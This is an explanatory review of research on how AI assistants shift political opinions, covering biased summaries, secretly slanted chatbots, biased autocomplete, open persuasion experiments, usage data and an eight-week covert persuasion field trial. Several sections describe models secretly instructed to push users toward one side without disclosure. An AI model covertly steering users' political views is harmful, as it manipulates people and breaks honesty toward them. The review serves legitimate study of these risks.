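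The experiments use different scales, so comparisons between them are rough. When people are evenly split on a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation (SD) is 50 percentage points, so a 10-point shift is 0.2 SDs. If opinions on a 0-to-100 agreement scale have an SD of 25 to 30 points, a 10-point shift is 0.33 to 0.4 SDs.

### Assistants with no instruction to persuade

An assistant can influence people through its choice of emphasis, even if nobody asked it to. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two events: the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some people read Wikipedia's accounts, and others read factually accurate summaries that GPT-4o wrote when asked for a plain, liberal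 or conservative version. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, on a scale where higher scores are further left. Readers of the plain GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57, a shift of 0.14 SDs to the left. The liberal summaries moved readers 0.28 SDs to the left, and the conservative summaries moved them 0.13 SDs to the right.

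The plain version matters most because it is closest to what an ordinary request would produce, but the evidence for its effect is fragile. Shu and colleagues found no clear effect when they analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, and Bayesian tests gave moderate support for no effect in each group.

The three GPT-4o versions had the same author, so the difference of about 0.4 SDs between the liberal and conservative versions must come from the text. The comparison with Wikipedia is harder to interpret because both the author and the text differ. The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by almost the same amount (0.18 to 0.21 points), so it shifted average opinion without narrowing the gaps between the groups. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives, which would widen the gap.

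Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested conversations instead of summaries. They first asked 43 models the policy questions from a national survey of American voters, and used the answers to identify the most liberal and most conservative models on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Then 1,523 Americans, recruited through the paid survey site Prolific, considered one proposal on each topic. On some topics they gave their opinion straight away, and on others they first chatted with a model for three minutes. Some of the models had a hidden instruction to argue for one side, while others were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

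Natural conversations moved people 0.2 percentage points away from the model's measured position, a shift indistinguishable from zero. The confidence interval allows a shift toward the model of at most 1 or 2 points, or about 0.03 SDs. The hidden instruction added 10.6 points, or about 0.2 SDs. The paper's abstract compares an average shift of 3.5 points with the effects of campaign advertising, but that average combines conversations with and without the instruction, so it overstates the effect of natural ones.

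A model's lean on survey questions may not show up in a short, natural chat. With the hidden instruction, 60% of conversations ended on the side the model had leaned toward on the survey questions. Without it, 50% did, which is no better than chance. The models may also have adapted to what people said.

Familiarity with the topic probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Most Americans already have a view on gun control, but few have one on the Seattle general strike. In an interview for Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Karell said that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect. These experiments suggest that asking an assistant an ordinary question shifts a person's opinion by between zero and 0.14 SDs, with the higher figure more plausible on obscure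 subjects. Both studies measured opinions only within the session, so neither shows whether the shifts last.

### Hidden slants

A company or government could also give an assistant a slant without telling its users. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues had about 300 Democrats and Republicans talk with a model that the researchers had secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In the other, they played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans, and showed the model their first plan for feedback.

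Democrats who talked with the conservative model moved about 8.4% of the budget from education and welfare to safety and veterans. Republicans who talked with the liberal model moved about 8.4% in the opposite direction. These figures compare participants' first and final plans and don't subtract any change among people who talked with the neutral model.

On the obscure topics, a slanted model often moved supporters of both parties in the same direction. But on a topic that conservatives tend to favor, the conservative model moved only Democrats, probably because Republicans already agreed with it. That would bring the parties' views closer together. On topics that liberals tend to favor, even the neutral model moved supporters of both parties to the left, and the liberal model moved them no further.

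About two-thirds of the people who used a slanted model recognized the slant, but Fisher and colleagues detected no difference in how far the model moved them compared with those who didn't. Partisan warnings did weaken ChatGPT's influence, but people saw them before the conversation, and the warnings gave them a reason to distrust the company. That may reduce influence more than noticing a slant during the conversation.

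Fisher and colleagues' design can't separate the effects of cues from those of arguments, but the transcripts contain some hints. On the obscure topics, 81% of opening messages requested information, often in the form "What is [topic]?", and only 6% of participants asked for the model's opinion. In the budget task, 48% asked for its opinion. People may therefore have used the model more as a reference work on the obscure topics and more as an adviser on the budget. The researchers required at least three messages in each task and measured the results immediately afterward.

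Writing tools can influence people without any conversation. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, which Science Advances published in March 2026. The 2,582 participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some used an AI tool that completed their sentences with arguments for one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the tool added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

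People who saw the AI's writing suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a 5-point scale than people who didn't. If opinions on that scale have a standard deviation of 1 to 1.5 points, the shift is 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. Roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift.

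The suggestions also changed people's opinions more than ready-made arguments did, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect. The rest doesn't look like cue-following, since most users didn't think the tool was taking a side. The researchers attribute it to users in effect writing the AI's view themselves, which can change what they believe. But people who accepted none of the suggestions also changed their opinions, so this can't be the full explanation. The survey came right after the essay, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts. The researchers also deliberately built the slant into the tool, and an ordinary writing assistant might have a much weaker one.

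### Moral values

Political opinions rest partly on values, which assistants may also be able to shift. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules that people should never break and one that favored whatever had the best overall consequences. Participants discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the versions and judged each dilemma after discussing it. Breaking a rule led to a better outcome in half the dilemmas, while both ways of reasoning rejected the harmful act in the other half. The researchers compared answers across the two halves to score each person's rule-based and outcome-based judgment separately.

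In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a model a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Right after the discussions, people who had talked with the rule-based model scored 0.90 SDs higher on rule-based judgment than those who had talked with the outcome-based model, and 0.98 SDs lower on outcome-based judgment. Two weeks later, these differences were still 0.53 and 0.73 SDs.

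These effects are large, but the sessions were unusually intensive, with about 50 exchanges per person. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their conclusion about a particular case without adopting the principle behind it.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, gives a better idea of whether the values carried over to politics. After the dilemmas, participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with 11 policies that the models had not discussed. The table shows the estimated effect that each model had on agreement with some of these policies by changing people's moral judgment.

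| Proposed policy | Rule-based model, through rule-based judgment | Outcome-based model, through outcome-based judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose abortion | −0.52 | +0.07 |
| Mandatory vaccination | −0.44 | +0.03 |
| Government surveillance | −0.29 | −0.03 |
| Ban on most private gun ownership | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| Death penalty | −0.20 (could be chance) | +0.12 |

The rule-based model reduced agreement with ten of the 11 policies, all except the death penalty, and reduced willingness to vote for all 11. The outcome-based model clearly changed how people judged the dilemmas, but none of its effects on support for the policies was statistically distinguishable from zero.

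Lyu and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They presented every policy as new, and people who think in terms of rules may prefer to leave things alone when acting could be wrong. People who think in terms of consequences can still disagree about what the consequences would be. A rule-based assistant might therefore make people more cautious about change in general, without moving them left or right.

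The evidence that values carried over is weaker than the table suggests. Each number is a model's effect on moral judgment multiplied by the statistical link between moral judgment and policy views. That link is a correlation, and such an indirect effect can appear even if people who talked with the model have the same average opinion of a policy as people who didn't. The models also gave verdicts and reasons together, so the design can't separate the effect of cues from the effect of arguments. Deference may account for part of the shift, since ChatGPT's advice on the trolley dilemma was about as influential without an argument as with one.

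### Open persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest set of persuasion experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to persuade the participant of a particular position. On average, the conversations moved opinions 9.4 points on a 0-to-100 scale, or 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions 15.9 points.

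People who initially disagreed moved further, by 15.2 points on average. The weighted-average model of following a source predicts this, because these people start further from the assistant's position. If they began at about 25 and the whole sample began at about 50 on average, both results imply that people gave the assistant's position (100) a weight of about 0.2. These starting points are guesses, but the pattern suggests that an assistant arguing for the same side with everyone would narrow the spread of opinions as well as move the average.

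*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising in experiments with 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for giving immigrants without legal status access to in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. They raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement in an earlier study. The chatbots had an advantage in these comparisons because they typically wrote more than 600 words, while the videos lasted a minute at most.

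In a second experiment, the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). An assistant that pushed everyone away from their own side would bring opinions together quickly, but such behavior is the opposite of sycophancy, and users would be unlikely to encounter it.

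AI models can also be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were given cash prizes and about eight paid hours to prepare. In text conversations, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI models by about 12.9.

The table puts the main results on a rough common scale.

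| Type of influence | Experiment | Approximate shift (SDs) | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat about a familiar issue | Aldahoul and colleagues | 0 | Not measured |
| Plain history summary instead of Wikipedia | Shu and colleagues | 0.14 | Not measured |
| Chat with a hidden instruction to take a side | Aldahoul and colleagues | 0.2 | Not measured |
| Slanted auto-complete | Williams-Ceci and colleagues | 0.3–0.5 | Not measured |
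| Open persuasion on two policies | Chen and colleagues | 0.3–0.4 | Not measured |
| Open persuasion on hundreds of issues | Hackenburg and colleagues, *Levers* | 0.3–0.4 | 36–42% after a month |
| Open persuasion, compared with expert debaters | Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI out-persuades* | 0.4–0.5 | Not measured |
| Long discussions of moral dilemmas | Lyu and colleagues | 0.7–0.8, on moral judgment | 59–74% after two weeks |

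### Why facts matter

The most direct evidence on how chatbots persuade comes from varying how they argue, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the *Levers* experiments by giving models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values moved opinions less than those given the simple instruction. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the conditions tested. Tailoring the argument to personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

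This suggests that participants responded more to the model's arguments than to its position as a cue. They could see which side it was on whether it made five claims or 25, so if they had simply been adopting its position, the extra claims should have made little difference.

The experiments with debaters support the same conclusion. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to replies of about the same length and speed as the debaters', its effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%, and it did no better than debaters who had since had extra coaching. The source was still an AI, so the lost influence must have come from the amount or speed of the writing. With length and speed matched, there was no sign that an AI source had an advantage of its own.

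However, a long list of facts can also make a source look knowledgeable, and people may then defer to it without weighing each claim. Few people can check 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation. A version of GPT-4o was more persuasive when told to use facts than under other instructions, even though fewer of its claims were accurate (62% compared with 78%). Telling another model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so falsehoods did not seem to be especially persuasive in themselves. But an impression of expertise could account for some of the effect, in which case the facts would be acting partly as a cue.

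Chen and colleagues used the same fact-based instructions as in *Levers* and found no overall gain in persuasion. The instructions increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those in which the chatbot urged people to take some action were more persuasive. This correlation may not be causal, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone who is already being persuaded.

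A 2025 Nature study by Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion in three elections and, in one version, banned the models from using facts. Lin and colleagues concluded that facts and evidence were important to persuasion. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. Facts probably account for much of the persuasion in many conversations, but how much depends on the model and on what it would have said anyway.

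Information also seems to matter less for what people do than for what they think. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get people in Britain to sign real petitions. In the first of two experiments, models instructed to use information raised support for the petition's cause by 0.20 SDs, compared with 0.07 for models given other instructions. But the share of people who signed rose by about the same amount either way, 12 and 13 percentage points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mostly among those who already did. A chatbot could therefore change how many people act on a view without making their views more alike.

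None of these political experiments included an assistant that stated its position without giving reasons, which would be the clearest test of a cue.

### Lasting effects and paid attention

There is little evidence on how long these shifts last. In the *Levers* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, so an initial shift of 9 points would have shrunk to between 3 and 4. But the participants had heard a forceful case for one side, and the smaller shifts from ordinary use might fade faster or slower.

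Researchers also chose the topics and brought people to the conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and both teams that ran large persuasion tests in Britain used paid participants. People in *Levers* could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes, so they were not talking only for the money. Still, they had already agreed to spend time on a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people may be unwilling to have such long, fact-heavy political discussions outside a study, because many have little interest in politics and are busy with other things.

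## How much influence reaches people in ordinary use?

Outside experiments, people usually have to raise politics with an assistant themselves. Many do before an election, but politics is a small part of what people ask about. In an eight-week field experiment, an assistant that quietly argued against its users' views barely changed those views.

### How many people ask

Estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information range from 8%, in a Pew Research Center survey, to 40%, in a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. CITP Blog compares the two figures and attributes the difference to how the surveys asked the question.

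*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible British voters just after the 2024 general election. When asked where they had gotten political information in the previous four weeks, 9% named AI chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 36% for social media. But when chatbot users were asked what they had used chatbots for, 32% said current affairs or political issues, which comes to 13% of all eligible voters. Someone who once asked a chatbot about a tax policy might report that use without thinking of the chatbot as a source of political information.

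American surveys also differ in what they count. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, but people don't always do what they plan. The 40% figure looks high next to other results from Pew. According to States United's *AI and Elections*, Pew found that about half of adults use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information of any kind. If 40% of adults had asked a chatbot about the election, nearly everyone who searches with chatbots would have done so. The 40% figure may therefore include other kinds of AI.

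Search engines also complicate the count, because many now show an AI-written summary above their results. CITP Blog cites a survey in which 65% of Americans said they see such summaries at least sometimes, though that figure covers searches on any subject. A voter who looks up a candidate may read an AI's account of them without thinking of it as using AI.

These summaries could reach people who would never ask a chatbot about politics, much as the evening news once reached people who were waiting for entertainment. They may also vary less from person to person than chatbot answers do, since a few search terms usually reveal less about someone's politics than a long conversation. Both features would tend to make public opinion more alike. However, readers can skip the summary or click the links below it, and none of these surveys measured how much weight people give it.

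### What people ask for

Companies' records don't depend on people's memories, although they count conversations instead of people. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, users asked whom or what to vote for.

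The broadest of these categories includes academic research on public policy and help with government services. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a narrower category, "politics and public record", and found that it made up about 0.5% of American conversations in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of these conversations produced an explanation, while 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20% compared with states that voted later.

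The general election brought a much larger increase. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests, people were much more likely to ask for help deciding. An assistant's cue should have the most influence on unfamiliar choices like these.

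A topic that makes up a small share of conversations can still reach a sizeable share of users. Suppose each user has 80 conversations with an assistant in the eight weeks before an election. If each conversation had a 0.51% chance of being about elections, 34% of users would have at least one. If each had a 0.01% chance of including a request for a voting recommendation, 0.8% of users would ask for one. The true shares of users in an ordinary eight weeks are probably lower, because the same politically interested people are likely to account for many of these conversations. Still, the example shows how surveys can find that many people use AI for election information when company records contain so few conversations about it.

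### Chatbots compared with search engines

Someone who asks a chatbot about immigration might otherwise have used a search engine. The chatbot's influence is therefore the difference between what the person believes after asking it and what they would have believed after searching.

Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 people in Britain use either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Research made people better at telling true statements from false ones, widening the gap between their ratings of the two by about 0.26 points. The difference between chatbots and search engines was only 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13.

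The researchers decided beforehand to treat any difference below 0.05 points as negligible. The interval extends beyond that in both directions, so the trial doesn't establish that the two methods teach people equally well, although a large difference is unlikely. Chatbot users finished in an average of 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the other group.

Opinions changed too. After people researched a topic, their agreement with progressive statements rose by about 0.23 points relative to conservative ones, again with no clear difference between chatbots and search engines. Without the search group, this shift could easily have been attributed to political bias in AI. The averages cannot show whether chatbot users' opinions became more alike than those of search users, who may have read a wider range of sources.

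In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic without telling participants. Neither instruction detectably changed what people believed, which seems to conflict with the large effects found in experiments where AI openly tried to persuade people. This may be because participants were looking for facts and the main outcome was agreement with factual statements. People who use an assistant as a reference work may be harder to persuade than people who have agreed to a debate.

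In the election survey, 47% of those who had used chatbots for political information said chatbots had influenced their perspective, and 62% saw chatbots as politically neutral. The 47% is weak evidence of how many people chatbots actually influenced, since Cohen's students denied that their party had influenced them when it clearly had.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what would happen if a company secretly gave its assistant a political goal. They built an AI platform with web search, voice chat and other features of commercial assistants, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks to get used to it, and those who already used AI could transfer their preferences from their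 usual assistant.

The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- **Quiet persuasion (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the assistant argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. Its instructions were to do so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, in one or two sentences and at most once per conversation.
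- **No persuasion (1,106 people).** The assistant had no instructions about UBI.
- **Open persuasion (632 people).** The assistant had no instructions about UBI during the eight weeks. In the final survey, each person then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in a typical persuasion experiment.

All three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs and money. AI companies also have a plausible reason to promote it, as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

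The researchers expected almost everyone in the first group to encounter the assistant's arguments, but after five weeks only a third had seen any mention of UBI. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for users in all three groups. By the end, 60% of the first group had seen UBI mentioned, although it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Some of these mentions were too hedged to count as an argument, and only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side.

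In the main result, being assigned to the slanted assistant shifted people's views an average of 0.034 SDs toward its side, about the size of a campaign advertisement's effect on a candidate's popularity. This is an intent-to-treat effect, so the average includes people who never saw the assistant mention UBI. One open conversation had an effect of 0.36 SDs. On a hypothetical vote for a UBI of $1,500 a month, the slanted assistant would make a difference of 1 percentage point and the open conversation 21 points.

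To estimate the effect on people the argument reached, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the share of people who had a persuasive conversation because of their assignment. That share was 51% among those who took the final survey, which gives an estimate of 0.068 SDs. The calculation assumes that the slanted instructions did not affect anyone who didn't have such a conversation.

| Type of influence | Effect (SDs) | 95% confidence interval |
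|---|---|---|
| Quiet persuasion, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Quiet persuasion, people it reached | 0.068 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Quiet persuasion, everyone with an opening for UBI in the day before the final survey | 0.099 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| Slanted assistant that people were paid to ask about social media | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| One openly persuasive conversation about UBI | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

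Low exposure therefore explains only part of the difference. Even among people the argument reached, quiet persuasion had less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The assistant also said much less about UBI when it brought it up, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversations.

Repeating these short remarks didn't seem to make them more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would give the assistant to make such remarks. The third of people with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of an effect building up over time.

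The influence may have faded between remarks. The effect was larger among people who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the last day before the final survey than among everyone who had one in the last week. But people who talk about money or work on a particular day may differ from others, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The experiment on social media gives better evidence about how influence fades. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It secretly argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 SDs. The effect was 0.10 SDs three weeks later and 0.03 SDs after about nine weeks, which could have been due to chance.

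### Pulling two sides together

The assistant in the UBI experiment argued against each person's existing view, so the experiment also tested whether an assistant could bring the two sides closer together. Initial opponents of UBI moved 0.057 SDs toward it, and initial supporters moved 0.022 SDs away, which narrowed the gap between them by about 0.08 SDs. If the two sides started 2 SDs apart, the gap would have shrunk by 4%.

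The open conversation moved opponents by 0.22 standard deviations and supporters by 0.42, which would close about a third of the same distance. The researchers did not plan these breakdowns in advance, and the estimates for quiet persuasion are too imprecise to show which group moved more.

An ordinary assistant would probably bring the camps together more slowly than one that takes the opposite side from every user, even if people heard its views as often and gave them as much weight. In the source-following model, the opposing assistant has a negative s. If s = −1, a user at +5 hears −5 and a user at −5 hears +5, and the distance between them shrinks twice as fast as it would if both heard 0. Real assistants tend to lean toward the user's view, which slows convergence further.

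The two camps here are supporters and opponents of UBI, not political parties. Because UBI has some appeal in both parties, bringing the camps closer together could leave the partisan gap almost unchanged.

### How far the result extends

Velez and colleagues conclude that hidden persuasion is likely to have modest effects, and that a company that pushed harder would risk being caught and losing users. The experiment supports the claim of modest effects well for a campaign on a single issue. Several features of the experiment, including payments for regular use and suggested topics, made persuasion easier than usual. Without the suggested topics, reaching 60% of the group would have taken an estimated 11 more weeks. On a subject like abortion, which came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform, an assistant trying to persuade users covertly would have had almost no opportunities.

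Other features made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and didn't train the models to be more persuasive. Participants had only four weeks to get to know the assistant, while many people have used ChatGPT for years. They also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, which could have put them on guard.

The result is weaker evidence about assistants with a general political slant. The experimental assistant had to work one policy into conversations about something else, whereas a general slant can affect the answer to any political question a user asks. A voter who asks about a bond measure gets a full answer about it, rather than two sentences in passing. The social media experiment is closer to this case, because people had deliberately raised the subject, and its effect was five times as large as the main result. But it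 compared a one-sided assistant with a balanced one, and ordinary assistants are usually less slanted than the one-sided assistant was.

Velez and colleagues argue that audits would be more likely to detect a general slant, because it would affect answers on many topics. That is probably true, but detection may do little to deter it. Audits have already found that most popular assistants lean left of center, and people still use them.

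The experiment found only a small downside for the company. Compared with people whose assistant had no instructions about UBI, those in the quiet persuasion group were 0.13 SDs more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, 0.12 SDs more likely to call it biased, and 0.11 SDs less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. Payment may have kept some of them on the platform, so the experiment is a weak test of whether users would leave.

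Velez and colleagues also point out that the people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose opinions are hard to change. This argument works better for national issues than for local ones. Even someone who follows politics closely may know nothing about the candidates for a county judgeship, and Anthropic found that requests for help deciding were more common in such contests.

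The participants were also more politically engaged than voters in general, and a larger share of them were Democrats. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. The researchers canceled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks after the first because the initial effect was so small, so it is unknown whether the change in opinions about UBI lasted.

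### Getting used to an assistant

People might give more weight to an assistant's answers as they get used to it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 992 people who talked to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The AI remembered earlier conversations with some participants, had a profile of others based on a long questionnaire, and had no personal information about the rest.

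In all three groups, people felt closer to the AI as the days passed and rated it as more competent and useful. Their stated willingness to take its advice also rose, by about 0.08 standard deviations per session. Personalization didn't speed up most of these changes, and after the first session, people with a personalized AI were less willing to take its advice than the others. The group with questionnaire profiles later caught up somewhat.

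Every group used an AI, so the study can't separate the effect of growing familiarity from that of answering the same survey every day. About 10% of those who began the sessions dropped out, and they may have been the people who liked the AI least. Relationship advice also differs from politics because it usually helps people pursue goals they already have.

The UBI experiment provides little evidence that familiarity makes an assistant more persuasive about politics. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the first four weeks, but the platform's influence did not grow over the next eight weeks. The effect was larger among people who had trusted the platform beforehand (0.060 SDs versus 0.021), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

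Familiarity could also reduce the influence of other sources. By the end of the study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than a friend or an expert. Two of the three groups had also become less comfortable asking people. If the same happened with politics, users might hear fewer rival cues, and an assistant could gain influence without becoming more persuasive.

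Long-term use also gives an assistant more information about each user. If its answers then follow users' opinions more closely but users trust the answers no more than before, s will rise while w stays the same, and convergence will slow.

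## Do opinions become more alike after people consult an assistant?

The most direct test so far found no sign that opinions become more alike. In it, people who discussed policies with an AI model moved in similar directions whichever model they used, but their opinions were slightly more spread out afterward. Another experiment, mostly on economic choices, found that AI advice brought the views of people on opposite sides closer together. Most persuasion experiments can't show whether opinions become more alike, because they report only how far the average opinion moved.

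### Talking with an AI and talking with other citizens

A deliberative poll measures how informed discussion changes opinions. A random sample of citizens takes a survey about policy, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts who disagree with each other. The participants then take the same survey again.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used the results of four American deliberative polls as a standard for judging AI influence. The study took 65 proposals from those polls and grouped them into 12 topics, half about taxes, benefits, energy or voting rules and half about how chatbots should behave. Each of 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, had a conversation with an AI model, and rated them again. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic, while a control group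 talked about travel. The six models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and included GPT-5 and Grok 4.

For the policy conversations, the researchers told the models only to keep their name and maker secret. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. Where deliberation had raised average support for a proposal, talking with an AI tended to raise it too. The control group showed no such pattern. Opinion change differed between models on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, and with 12 tests that difference could easily be chance.

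The standard deviation of opinions rose after the AI conversations, by 0.11 points on the political topics and 0.10 on the chatbot topics, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls. If it started at about 3, which is a guess, these are changes of about 4%. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but widened by 0.03 points after the AI conversations, a change well within the range of chance.

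The evidence that AI increased the spread is weak. The rise from before to after the conversations was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). If discussing the topic had no more effect on spread than discussing travel, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. Some of the rise may therefore come from participants answering the same questions twice. Changes in spread are also harder to detect than changes in averages, and only a quarter of the participants were in the control group.

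The evidence against a large fall in the spread of opinions is more convincing. In the source-following model, if everyone received the same answer and gave it a weight of 0.1, a standard deviation of 3 points would fall to 2.7. These results show no sign of a drop that large.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the contrast with deliberation, though they didn't test this. A model may challenge people less than fellow citizens with opposing views do. The suggested opening message may also have encouraged the models to follow the user, because it asked the model to be a "discussion partner" and help the participant explore their own views. People who simply ask what a wealth tax would do might get more similar answers. The comparison with deliberation is also loose, because the deliberative polls were held in earlier years with different people, who had briefing materials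 and experts as well as conversation.

### How averages can move together without opinions converging

An average shift depends only on the mean of everyone's changes. The spread also depends on who moves. In terms of variance, which is the square of the SD,

new variance = old variance + variance of the changes + 2 × covariance of the changes with the starting opinions.

The covariance between people's starting opinions and their changes in opinion is negative when those who started high tend to move down relative to everyone else. The spread of opinions shrinks only if this covariance is negative enough.

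Suppose four people start at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a 0-to-10 scale. The first two belong to one party and the last two to the other. In each case below, the average rises from 5 to 5.5.

| What happens | Final opinions | SD of everyone | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2.24 | 4.0 |
| Everyone moves up by the same amount | 2.5, 4.5, 6.5, 8.5 | 2.24 | 4.0 |
| Everyone moves a fifth of the way to 7.5 | 3.1, 4.7, 6.3, 7.9 | 1.79 | 3.2 |
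| People move by different amounts, unrelated to where they started | 3.5, 3.5, 5.5, 9.5 | 2.45 | 4.0 |
| People who started higher move up more | 2.2, 4.4, 6.6, 8.8 | 2.46 | 4.4 |

The last two rows have nearly the same SD, but the assistant reinforces the differences between people only in the last one. An increase in the SD is therefore not, by itself, evidence of sycophancy.

Scattered changes in opinion could easily explain the increase in spread in *DeliberationBench*. If the changes had an SD of 0.8 points and were unrelated to people's starting opinions, they would raise an SD of 3 to about 3.1. On the political topics, individual ratings moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points, although some of that is because people often answer the same question slightly differently the second time. The nearly unchanged partisan gap fits this explanation but doesn't rule out reinforcement,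 because a 4% increase in every difference between people would have widened a partisan gap of 2 points by only 0.08.

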